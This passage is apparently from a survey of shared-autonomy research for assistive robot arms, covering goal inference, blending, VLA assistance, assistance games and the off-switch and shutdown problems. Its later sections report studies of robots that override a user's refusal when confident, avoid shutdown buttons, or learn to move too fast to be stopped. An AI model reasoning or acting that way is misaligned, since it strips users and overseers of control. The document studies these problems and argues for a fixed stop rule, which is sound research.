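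Aronson and Admoni prove that, for a user who follows the roughly efficient model, the expected loss from the robot's wrong moves shrinks towards zero as the stakes rise, because a user with more to lose is far more likely to push the joystick in a way that reveals their goal. The guarantee does not hold for joysticks with modes, because the best push available to the user can be the same for both goals even when the best robot movement differs.

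They tested this with 12 people, recruited through a university and by word of mouth, and report no disabilities among them. Because of the pandemic, the participants set up a joystick and an eye tracker at home and steered a robot arm in the laboratory over a video link. They had to grasp one of two cups, four times each with predictions based on the joystick, gaze, or both. Across all trials, adding gaze made no measurable difference. In 21 of the 47 usable trials with both signals, the system identified a goal from gaze within the first 20 seconds, and those trials were shorter and took less joystick input than trials with the joystick prediction alone. However, the researchers sorted the trials afterwards rather than assigning people to look early, so part of the difference may come from people being surer of themselves on those attempts.

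Gaze alone was worse than the joystick alone. In 33 of the 95 gaze trials that the researchers counted, the person never looked at either cup in a way the system could use. But an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation* (Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni, 2021), had found that gaze predicted goals better than the control input did. The two findings can both be true if the joystick is more accurate at the moments when a prediction would change what the robot does, and accuracy at those moments matters more than average accuracy over the whole movement.

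The robot can include speech in the same calculation. Suppose the diner has made one push to the left and then says "potato". Allowing for mishearing, the word might have a likelihood of 0.05 if the goal is the carrot and 0.9 if it is either potato. Multiplying and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.08 for the carrot, 0.69 for the middle potato and 0.23 for the other potato. The word nearly rules out the carrot but doesn't distinguish between the potatoes, so the middle one is more likely only because of the earlier push.

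### Blending two commands

The robot now has a belief and the user is still pushing the stick. An arbitration rule has to turn the user's command and the robot's into one movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, set out the best-known answer, which their conference paper had introduced the year before. The robot picks the most likely goal, works out the next movement $P$ towards it, and mixes this with the user's command $U$:

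$$\text{output} = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha)\,U$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has direct control, and at 1 the stick has no effect. Suppose the diner pushes the fork 10 mm straight ahead, and the robot's route to the carrot calls for 8 mm ahead and 6 mm to the left. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the fork moves 9 mm ahead and 3 mm to the left. The fork will still reach the carrot even if the diner's aim is fairly poor.

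Many older forms of help fit the formula. A wheelchair that nudges its driver away from obstacles is blending the driver's command with a repelling force at a fixed $\alpha$. An arm that takes over for the last few centimetres of a grasp has an $\alpha$ that jumps from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa argued that $\alpha$ should instead depend on how much confidence the robot has in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence uses distance:

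$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

$d$ is the distance to the predicted goal and $D$ is a cut-off. If $D$ is 20 cm, confidence $c$ is 0.25 when the fork is 15 cm from the carrot and 0.75 when it is 5 cm away. A timid robot keeps $\alpha$ small even when $c$ is high, and an aggressive one makes $\alpha$ large even when $c$ is low. In a 2012 study, eight people steered a robot arm by moving their bodies, and aggressive help suited them better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

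The two commands in a blend can cancel each other out. If the diner pushes right and the robot pulls left equally hard with $\alpha = 0.5$, the fork stays where it is. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that this can't trap the user except in contrived cases, such as a robot that opposes every possible push in exactly the proportion needed to stop it. Outside those cases, some push gets the fork moving again, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the user will find that push or that the fork will then go anywhere useful.

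The hard part of using the formula is choosing $\alpha$. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) warns that the formula is deceptively simple, since the right weight depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the robot is. Engineers still use it, for example in *BlenDAgger* (2026), which applies confidence-based blending to robot training, where a person corrects a robot while it practises. The person gets more control when their commands differ from what the robot predicted, when they push hard, or when the scene looks unlike the robot's training data. The system also smooths the weight over time to avoid surprising the person with a sudden change.

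A more basic weakness of blending is that the robot commits to one goal. After a single push, the robot in the dinner example estimates a 40% chance that the diner doesn't want the carrot, yet it can only pull towards the carrot. Lowering $\alpha$ weakens that pull but doesn't improve its direction. Averaging can also combine two good plans into a bad one. If the diner steers to the left of a water glass and the robot steers to the right, an even mixture heads for the glass.

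### Minimising the expected cost

Alternatively, the robot can choose a movement that does reasonably well across all the user's possible goals. Suppose it can send the fork straight at the carrot or take an intermediate path between the carrot and the middle potato. How well each path works depends on what the diner wants, taking into account any need to correct course later.

| Path | If carrot | If middle potato | If right-hand potato | Expected cost after one push | After two |
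|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the carrot | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4.6 | **3.3** |
| Intermediate | 4 | 4 | 7 | **4.3** | 4.1 |

After one push, going straight for the carrot has an average cost of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 10 = 4.6$, and the intermediate path has an average cost of 4.3. So the robot takes the intermediate path instead of committing to the carrot, although the carrot is already at least twice as likely as either other morsel. After the second push, it goes for the carrot. A robot that predicts one goal and then blends would never propose the intermediate path, because that path isn't the best way to reach any of the three morsels.

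This robot can also start helping before the diner touches the stick. When all three goals are equally likely, the intermediate path scores 5.0 and the direct one 6.7, where lower is better. Under the distance rule above, a blending robot that starts more than 20 cm from the food contributes nothing until the user steers it closer.

The full version of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the user's goal. An exact solution would have to consider everything the user might do next and everything the robot might learn from it, which is far too much computation for an arm that has to respond at once. Javdani and colleagues therefore use an approximation called hindsight optimization. The robot chooses its next action as if it would learn the true goal immediately afterwards:

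$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g p(g)\, Q_g(x, a)$$

Here $Q_g(x,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then reaching goal $g$ in the best possible way. The costs in the table are values of $Q_g(x,a)$.

A robot that plans as if it will learn the goal in a moment has no reason to seek information, so it never moves just to see how the user reacts. That would be a flaw in many applications, but it is mostly an advantage in an arm that helps someone eat, because the user keeps supplying information anyway and few people would enjoy a fork that moved towards food only to test their reaction.

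Two further details made the method practical. A robot can usually reach a goal in several ways, such as the different angles at which a fork can enter a potato, and Javdani and colleagues show that it can compute the cost of each way separately and use the lowest. They also add a penalty for departing from the user's command, equal to the squared difference between that command and the robot's action. The robot therefore treats the command both as evidence about the goal and as an instruction it is penalized for not following.

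A study of ten people, nine of them men, compared hindsight optimization with predict-then-blend. All ten had experience in robotics, and the paper mentions no disabilities. Each person used two joysticks to steer an arm to a canteen, a block and a glass, picking up each object once with each system. Half used hindsight optimization first. Hindsight optimization was faster ($p = 0.006$) and needed less input from the user ($p = 0.021$).

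The participants did not like it more than blending. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to use it at 4.1 on average, against 4.9 for blending, and they leaned towards blending when they had to choose. The researchers had expected the opposite, although with ten participants the differences were not statistically significant. One participant admitted to being a little faster with it but disliked the feeling that the system had "a mind of its own".

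The recordings suggest one reason. Some people who liked hindsight optimization had changed how they steered, letting the arm do most of the moving and adding only enough input to pick out the right object. One of them gave no input along one of the three axes, because the arm was already moving towards all the objects in that direction. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests that they wanted a different route to the same object. The method assumes that users steer as they would without help, and neither group did. In 2018, Javdani and a larger group extended the method to teams in which a person and a robot act separately on related goals. The cup experiment with eye tracking also used the method.

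### Confident wrong guesses and goals missing from the list

Choosing by expected cost protects the user only to the extent that the robot's probabilities are accurate. After two pushes to the left, the robot estimates a 2% chance that the diner wants the right-hand potato, so it heads for the carrot. If a tremor caused those pushes and the diner wanted the right-hand potato, the robot has chosen the path with a cost of 10.

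More input from the user normally corrects such a mistake, but in some systems it can make it worse. In Aronson and Admoni's gaze-only trials, a stray glance at the wrong cup could send the arm towards it. The person then had to steer away while watching the arm and the wrong cup to avoid a collision, and the system counted this as further evidence that they wanted that cup. Pushing the joystick all the way didn't help, because the system predicted the goal from gaze alone. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave up and switched to the cup the robot had chosen.

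The distance rule for blending can go wrong in a similar way. Under this rule, the robot becomes more confident that the diner wants a piece of food as the fork gets closer to it. If the fork passes a carrot on its way to a potato, the robot becomes most confident about the carrot just as the diner is trying to get past it. If the robot then pulls the fork closer to the carrot, its confidence rises again.

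A different failure occurs when the user wants something that isn't on the robot's list of goals. Suppose the diner is reaching for a bread roll, but the list contains only the three morsels. Each push is unlikely under all three goals, with a likelihood of 0.02 for the carrot and 0.01 and 0.001 for the other two. Bayes' rule rescales these so that they add up to 1, which gives the carrot a probability of 0.65 after one push and 0.80 after two. That is slightly more confidence than the robot had when the diner did want the carrot. The rescaling keeps only how well the goals fit relative to one another, so the result doesn't show that they all fit badly.

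*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a robot that checks whether any goal it knows can explain the user's input. If none can, it gives control back to the user, watches them do the new task, and tries to learn the goal behind it so that it can help next time.

This deals with the bread roll, but only if the robot can tell an unfamiliar goal from clumsy steering. The pushes of someone with a strong tremor may fit every goal poorly, including the right one. If the robot then treats the goal as unknown, it withdraws its help from a person who needs it badly. The likelihoods have to come from people who steer like the user, and most participants in these experiments probably don't.

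Assistance games depend on the same sort of inference and are exposed to the same errors.

### Replacing the list with a general model

Someone has to write the list of goals, and a kitchen has more possible tasks than anyone will write down. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) can reduce the need for such a list because they are trained on a wide range of tasks. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces robot movements. In an independent benchmark, however, the VLA π0.5 succeeded only about 47% of the time. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Assistron* that such models often interpret the task correctly and move toward the right object, but then fail to grasp or release it properly.

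In the Assistron system, the user helps with the parts that go wrong. The user says what they want, and software transcribes it for the vision-language-action model π0.5, which starts moving the arm. A second, much smaller network checks images from the robot's wrist camera for signs that the gripper is about to interact with something. If it detects this and π0.5 is about to open or close the gripper, the system pauses the gripper and signals the user, on a screen and through the joystick, to take over. The user lines up the gripper and completes the grasp, then π0.5 continues. The user can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

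While the user is steering, the system applies Bayes' rule again, this time to movements instead of goals:

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\,p(a)$$

The prior $p(a)$ is the VLA's distribution over sensible movements in the current situation. The stick command $u$ counts as a noisy measurement of the movement $a$ that the user intends. If the VLA's movements cluster around a single option, the result is much like a blend of the VLA's movement and the user's command. For instance, if the VLA's movements have a variance of 4 and the user's command has a variance of 1, the user gets 80% of the weight and the VLA 20%.

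The difference appears when the VLA has two options, such as passing the water glass on either side. If the diner pushes left, the measurement favours the routes on the left, so the arm goes left. A linear blend might mix the diner's push with a route to the right and steer the arm towards the glass. The real system only approximates the measurement-based calculation, by nudging the VLA towards the user's command at each step as it generates a movement, without retraining it.

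Song and colleagues tested Assistron with 17 able-bodied newcomers aged 18 to 40. Each had to make a table match a photograph that the robot hadn't seen. This meant opening a drawer, putting a grape in it, putting an avocado in a box, and standing a marker pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. They did the task with Assistron, with the joystick alone, and by giving spoken instructions to the VLA alone, with a seven-minute limit.

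| System | Share of the five subtasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |
| VLA alone, by voice | 13.7% | ran out of time |

Assistron did slightly worse than the joystick on both measures, but people using it were steering or speaking for only 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds. Song and colleagues say that this halves the active control time, but even if people using the joystick were busy for all 306 seconds, the reduction is closer to 40%. Participants reported much less mental and physical effort with Assistron. They also rated it as quicker than the joystick, although it was slower, and they trusted it less.

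Users who were slower with the joystick tended to save more time with Assistron, with a correlation of 0.76. Song and colleagues conclude that less proficient users benefit more, which would be encouraging for people with motor impairments. But part of that correlation comes from how the time saved is calculated. It is the joystick time minus the Assistron time, so anyone whose joystick run was slow by chance will appear to save a lot.

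In a separate comparison on the task of putting the grape in the drawer, the Bayesian method produced shorter paths than both linear blending and the joystick alone, and it was faster than the joystick alone. This comparison is better evidence for the steering method itself than the larger study, which didn't include linear blending.

This method has a milder version of the missing-goal problem, because it assumes that the user's correction is something the VLA might have done anyway. In one run, the VLA kept working at an open drawer after the user had told it to fetch the grape, and the user had to back the arm away by hand before it moved on. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wants a movement the VLA would not produce may struggle against it, and they suggest that future versions detect this and switch to plain joystick control.

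### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

A robot's wrong guess about the user's goal does less damage if the user notices it early. But when two objects lie in almost the same direction, an arm that takes the shortest path to one looks just like an arm heading for the other. The user can't tell whether to intervene, so they keep steering.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot move in a way that gives its guess away. For each candidate movement, the robot calculates how likely a person would be to make it if they wanted the inferred goal, and how likely if they wanted the most similar alternative. The legibility of a movement $a$ is the logarithm of the ratio:

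$$L(a) = \log \frac{p(a \mid g^*)}{\max_{g \neq g^*} p(a \mid g)}$$

Suppose the robot infers that the diner wants the middle potato. Moving straight ahead might have a likelihood of 0.30 for that potato and 0.28 for the carrot, giving a legibility of 0.07. Swinging slightly to the right, away from the carrot, might have likelihoods of 0.25 and 0.05, giving a legibility of 1.6. The robot picks the movement with the highest total of legibility and progress, with a weight that sets how much legibility counts.

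In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that were very close together. Halfway through, the program paused and asked them which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary shared autonomy, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With a moderate weight on legibility, they were right 96% of the time, and doubling the weight raised this only to 99%.

Another 15 people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart, five times with legible motion and five times without. Legible motion reduced their control effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. Each reach took longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm no longer took the shortest path. Liu and colleagues report no disabilities in either group. They also arranged the targets so that ordinary motion would be ambiguous,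 which is when legible motion can help most.

The paper doesn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, though it acknowledges that legible motion could then make the error harder to ignore. The arbitration rule adds to this concern. The user's share of control starts at 0.6 and falls towards 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal. The paper describes the starting point as full user control, but the robot supplies 40% of the movement even when it is unsure. When the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely, whatever its confidence. This works if the user lets go after seeing that the robot understood them, but a diner who lets go because they are full gets another potato.

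### Checking a spoken request before moving

A robot that takes spoken requests can ask about an unclear goal before it moves. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) presents such a system, built for a small robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The system listens for the wake phrase "Hey Rudi" and passes the audio that follows directly to a large language model. The model fills in a form with fields such as the object and the destination, but doesn't control the arm. For example, it turns "bring the cup up so I can drink" into a request to move the cup to a position near the mouth.

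A separate program with fixed rules then checks the form. The form must be valid and name the object and destination unambiguously, and the robot must have learned the task and have permission to do it. The camera must also be able to see the object, and the movement must stay within limits on speed and reach. If something is missing or unclear, the system asks about it. If the person says "Bring that," for example, it asks them to name the object. If any other check fails, the arm stays still. A remark to a carer should not produce a form at all.

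VoiceGuard works without probabilities over goals because its list of tasks is short and closed. Each task has its own small VLA, trained on 50 demonstrations of bringing one object to one place. If the user asks for a bread roll and it isn't on the list, VoiceGuard refuses, whereas the Bayesian robot would have assigned a high probability to the carrot. The user then can't have the roll until someone trains the robot to fetch it. The checks also can't catch a form that is complete but wrong. If the language model enters "cup" when the user said something else, and a cup is in view, the request passes.

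A separate detector on the wheelchair's own computer listens constantly for the word "stop" and halts the arm without using the language model or the network. In tests it stopped the arm 20 times out of 20, usually within about a fifth of a second of the end of the word.

The rest of the evidence is preliminary. Xiao spoke 60 commands, 20 of them ambiguous or not meant for the robot, and the system handled 55 correctly. It completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps. The tests did not compare the system with a joystick or another voice system, and all the participants worked in the laboratory. When Xiao and Cossovich reported these results, a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review. It will examine how they phrase requests and how they respond when the robot asks a question back.

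## Why would a robot that chooses its own actions give way to the person?

The wheelchair-mounted arm that halts at the word "stop" follows a rule that applies whatever the robot has inferred about the user's goal. A robot could also halt without such a rule. If a robot built to get the diner what they want isn't sure that they want the potato on its fork, the word "stop" is good evidence that they don't, which gives the robot a reason to put the potato down.

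These two robots would seem to behave the same way for most of a meal. They differ when the diner says "stop" but the robot is almost certain that the diner wants the potato. The robot with the rule still halts, while the robot that relies on evidence might conclude that the diner misspoke and carry on.

Relying on evidence still has an advantage over a fixed rule. A robot that yields because it is unsure can respond to a frown or a turned head, while a rule covers only the commands that somebody thought to list.

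### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the robot that relies on evidence its standard mathematical form, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from how they behave, and the game makes this a joint effort. It consists of

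$$\langle S,\ A_u,\ A_r,\ T,\ \Theta,\ R,\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A_u$ and $A_r$ are the actions open to the user and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. $\Theta$ contains every version of what the user might want, and only the user knows the true one, $\theta$. $R(s, a_u, a_r; \theta)$ is the reward, which the user and the robot both receive. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and each $\theta$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

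This is assistance as Jarrassé and colleagues defined it, with two agents sharing one cost function, except that the robot no longer knows the function. It also avoids a problem with plain imitation. A robot that watched someone drink coffee every morning and adopted their reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the user's reward, so it tries to get coffee for the user, much as the friend in Castelfranchi's account wants the diner to eat.

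In the definition, $\theta$ never changes, but the robot doesn't have to keep delivering potatoes to someone who is full. The game can handle this case if $\theta$ describes how much the person enjoys food at every level of hunger and the state includes how hungry they are. The robot then has to estimate their hunger as well as $\theta$.

The user has a reason to teach the robot because they share a reward. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with no idea of $\theta$ would conclude that this person prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers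 that they value both about equally and makes the mixed batch, worth 50. Doing what an expert would do alone is therefore not always the best way to show a robot what one wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP, the kind of hidden-state problem that hindsight optimization solves approximately. The robot doesn't need a record of what has happened so far, as long as it keeps its current belief about $\theta$.

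### What it is worth to let the person decide

The same four researchers then asked whether such a robot would let someone switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can act without waiting, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and let the person decide.

At the restaurant, the fork is near the diner's mouth with a piece of potato on it. The arm can deliver the bite at once. It can put the fork down. Or it can hold the bite where the diner can see it and wait for a yes or a no. Let $U$ be the value of the bite to the diner, with no bite counting as 0. Delivering it at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, the average over the robot's uncertainty, and putting the fork down is worth 0. A diner who knows what they want accepts the bite when $U$ is positive and refuses it otherwise, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. This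 can't be worse than either alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ \geq\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\ 0)$$

The proof is that $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0 for every value of $U$, so its average is at least 0 and at least the average of $U$.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the diner wants the bite. The bite is worth 1 if they want it and −2 if they don't, because an unwanted bite is worse than a missed one.

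- Acting is worth $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-2) = 0.1$.
- Stopping is worth 0.
- Letting the diner decide is worth $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$.

The robot gains 0.6 by waiting, all of it from bites that the diner turns down. It chooses to wait without any rule about obedience or preference for being on or off. If the diner never errs, waiting is strictly the best option as long as the robot gives some probability to the bite being welcome and some to its being unwelcome.

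The result holds only if the diner's answer reflects what the diner wants. If the "no" came from a loose wire that cut out at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.05, half of what acting is worth, and the robot would do better to bypass the wire. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same comparison with lightning. If a designer models the user as just another random event, the robot loses its reason to leave the switch alone.

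### Wrong answers and unwelcome questions

Real diners press the wrong button, and some have a tremor that makes them do it often. Suppose the diner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not they want the bite. Waiting is then worth

$$0.7(1-e) - 0.6e = 0.7 - 1.3e$$

This stays above 0.1, the value of acting, until $e$ reaches about 0.46. A robot this unsure should wait even for someone whose answers are only slightly better than a coin toss.

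That margin shrinks quickly as the robot learns. The values of 1 and −2 stay the same below, and only the robot's confidence changes.

| Chance that the diner wants the bite | Value of acting | Value of waiting, with no errors | Error rate at which acting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 46% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |

If a robot gives way because it is uncertain what the user wants, the user has the most control when the robot hardly knows them. After a few weeks of meals, the robot might well be 99% sure that the user wants potatoes. It would then have reason to ignore a refusal from anyone who errs more than one time in fifty, as many joystick users do.

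A flat error rate is a crude model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and the probability of a yes is $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where this $e$ is the constant 2.718 and a higher $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 1$, the diner accepts 73% of the bites they want and 12% of those they don't, and waiting is worth 0.44 at the 70% belief. When the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

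$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is how steeply the chance of a yes rises as the bite gets better, and $C$ is the event that the diner overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the loss the robot would expect if those corrections were random. The first term is what the robot gains because they are not random, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

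Their example of someone a robot shouldn't defer to is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have a big red off switch. They add that the argument clearly doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. They are right about judgement, but the formula uses a single variable, $e$, for all errors. A diner who knows what they want but whose hand slips produces the same $e$ as a diner who is confused. The sensible remedy for a slipping hand is a better button or a second way to say no, and the robot has no reason to trust that diner's judgement less.

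If the interruption from each question also reduces the expected value of asking by $c$, waiting is better than acting at the 70% belief when $1.3e + c$ is below 0.6. With a diner who errs 10% of the time, the robot should therefore ask unless $c$ is more than 0.47, almost half the value of a good bite. At the 99% belief, asking isn't worthwhile if $c$ is above 0.02, even if the diner never errs. Skipping the question then seems reasonable for someone talking with friends, who doesn't want to approve fifty bites one by one.

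However, waiting in this game can mean two different designs. One arm asks before every bite, while another moves in slowly without asking and leaves the diner a working way to refuse. The second design hardly burdens a contented diner, so a high $c$ is a reason to drop the questions but a poor reason to remove the way to refuse.

A designer can make the robot more deferential by making it less sure of itself, but this also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that artificial doubt does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. For example, an arm that asks about each pea separately is very deferential but of little use. Too little doubt is worse, though. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only partly rational, the robot leaves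 its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

### When the person cannot see or say enough

The off-switch result assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Suppose the soup has cooled and the arm has measured its temperature, but the diner refuses it because they can still see steam. If the robot waits, the diner misses soup they would have wanted had they known it was cool enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved that a robot with private information sometimes avoids being switched off even when it plays optimally and the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less. The robot could show the diner the soup's temperature, but it is less clear what to do when its information doesn't fit on a display.

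A user may also know what they want but be unable to communicate it in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with building blocks. A person and a robot have started a small tower, and each has one block left to place. The person wants both blocks at the side. The other possible goal has one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns a 25% probability to the person's real goal.

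The person puts a block at the side. Someone with their goal would always do so, and someone with the other goal would do so half the time, since either block could come first. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4$$

The robot still thinks the other goal is more likely and puts its block on top. The person can't prevent this by starting with the top block, because that spoils the shape straight away. Whenever the robot's starting belief is below one third, no move the person makes on this turn will produce the right shape, even though the robot is uncertain and updates its belief correctly.

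Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that treats the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted a block on top would do better to place that one, since it leaves no doubt about the rest. So when the person places a block at the side, the robot becomes nearly 100% sure that both belong there. They prove that when the person loses nothing by signalling this way, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy.

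This robot was tested by computation, not with people. Someone who has never thought about signalling might start at the side even though they want a block on top, and the robot would then be highly confident in the wrong shape and build it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer earlier doubts of this kind by pointing out that the robot at least responds strongly to what the person does. This gives users a way to steer it, but they have to discover which actions signal which goals.

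### When obedience costs the person something

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which a person gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The paper compares a blindly obedient robot with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on those preferences. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, the inferring robot does better on average, which it can do only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best one. It eventually helps error-prone people most, though it takes longer to learn from them.

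Suppose the diner wants peas at one meal in twenty and carrots at the rest, and presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whichever they want. If they press "peas", the probability that they want peas rises from 5% to only 32%. The inferring robot therefore brings carrots. It is right about two times in three, so on average it does better than the obedient robot, which brings peas.

On the remaining third of evenings, the diner wanted something unusual and asked for it correctly. Most people would find that maddening. In the model, the robot can't ask "Peas?" as a waiter would, but a second press of the button would raise the probability that the diner wants peas to 81%.

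A simpler robot avoids the problem by ignoring the diner's history and assuming the diner has the preferences that best explain the order, a method called maximum likelihood. After one press, it brings peas. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot is at least as obedient to a first order as any other robot that infers preferences. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it also acts the same way whether or not its designer has correctly estimated how often the person errs.

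All this assumes that the robot can represent what the person cares about. Imagine an arm that scores bites by size alone, with small as −1, medium as 0 and large as 1, and learns a single weight for size. Large bites score highest if the weight is positive and small ones if it is negative, so medium bites never score highest on their own. If a diner orders medium bites because large ones make them choke, the arm will always give them something else. Milli and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that there are some orders such a robot will never follow.

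In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a richer model and toward obedience. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks how often its own model would have led it to do the same. If the model would often have led it to act differently, the model probably lacks something, and the robot keeps obeying.

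### Is a fixed stop safer?

A trial period works only if the robot can recognise its own mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software treats two different actions as one. If a robot arm had this flaw and couldn't distinguish lukewarm soup from hot soup, its choices would match every order for "soup", so it would pass its trial and then serve scalding soup.

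Carey's main example has a robot choose between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth $2 - 52\theta$. Since $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever $\theta$ is. Telling it to shut down only gives it information about $\theta$, which can't change its choice. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50. These cases lower the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up, since none of them is worth more than 2.

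If the robot has a rule that it always shuts down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. The expected value is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. The rule turns a losing game into a winning one because it still works when the rest of the software is wrong.

The off-switch game's theorem is still true, but it applies to robots with correct beliefs, and people mostly press a stop button when they suspect the robot's beliefs are wrong. Carey therefore argues for a simple module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code short enough to verify. The wheelchair arm's "stop" detector is already close to this.

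A fixed rule also has a weakness, because a robot that takes the rule into account may avoid situations in which it applies. In Carey's example, once there is a route to the risky action that doesn't pass the button, the faulty robot takes it and the game is a losing one again. A dining arm's controller trained to maximise delivered bites could similarly learn, without any intent to avoid being stopped, to make the last movement too fast for anyone to say "stop".

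Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, and the person gets no help. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have gained by carrying on, a tiny benefit from avoiding the shutdown button is enough to make the robot avoid it.

Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version of this problem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. It applies to agents that have consistent preferences and don't mind tampering with a shutdown button in itself. Such an agent prevents its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and causes its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is shut down. Uncertainty about the user's goal keeps a robot from interfering with the button only while it expects the user's decision to be better than its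 own. The robot that is 99% sure about potatoes no longer expects this, because its user errs 5% of the time.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes putting the stop command inside the assistance game. The person sends it as a separate message alongside their preferences about the task, and the robot must rank tasks and rank being on or off independently of each other. A long history of eating potatoes then can't outweigh "stop", because the robot doesn't treat the command as evidence about whether the person wants potatoes.

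The case for a fixed stop seems strong for an assistive arm. The command is short, users need it most when something has gone wrong, and halting a fork in mid-air does little harm. But stopping could hurt someone whom a robot is lifting out of the bath, so that robot needs a definition of "stop" that doesn't mean letting go. The off-switch game sets the value of stopping to 0, which leaves out this kind of harm.

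But a stop rule only specifies what the robot must not do. Getting the diner their potatoes still takes inference, so designers will probably need both, with the stop rule taking priority.

The inference is open to a philosophical objection even when the software has no bugs. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being uncertain which utility function a person has is different from being uncertain whether they have one. If some values can't be measured against each other, as Isaiah Berlin held, there may be no true $\theta$ for the robot to infer. This hardly matters for a piece of potato, which a diner can accept or refuse without a theory of value. It matters more for a stroke patient torn between eating in comfort and struggling with a fork to regain the use of a hand. A robot that assumes there is a right answer will keep collecting evidence about it, when the patient instead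 needs to make a choice.

### From ten goals to $10^{400}$

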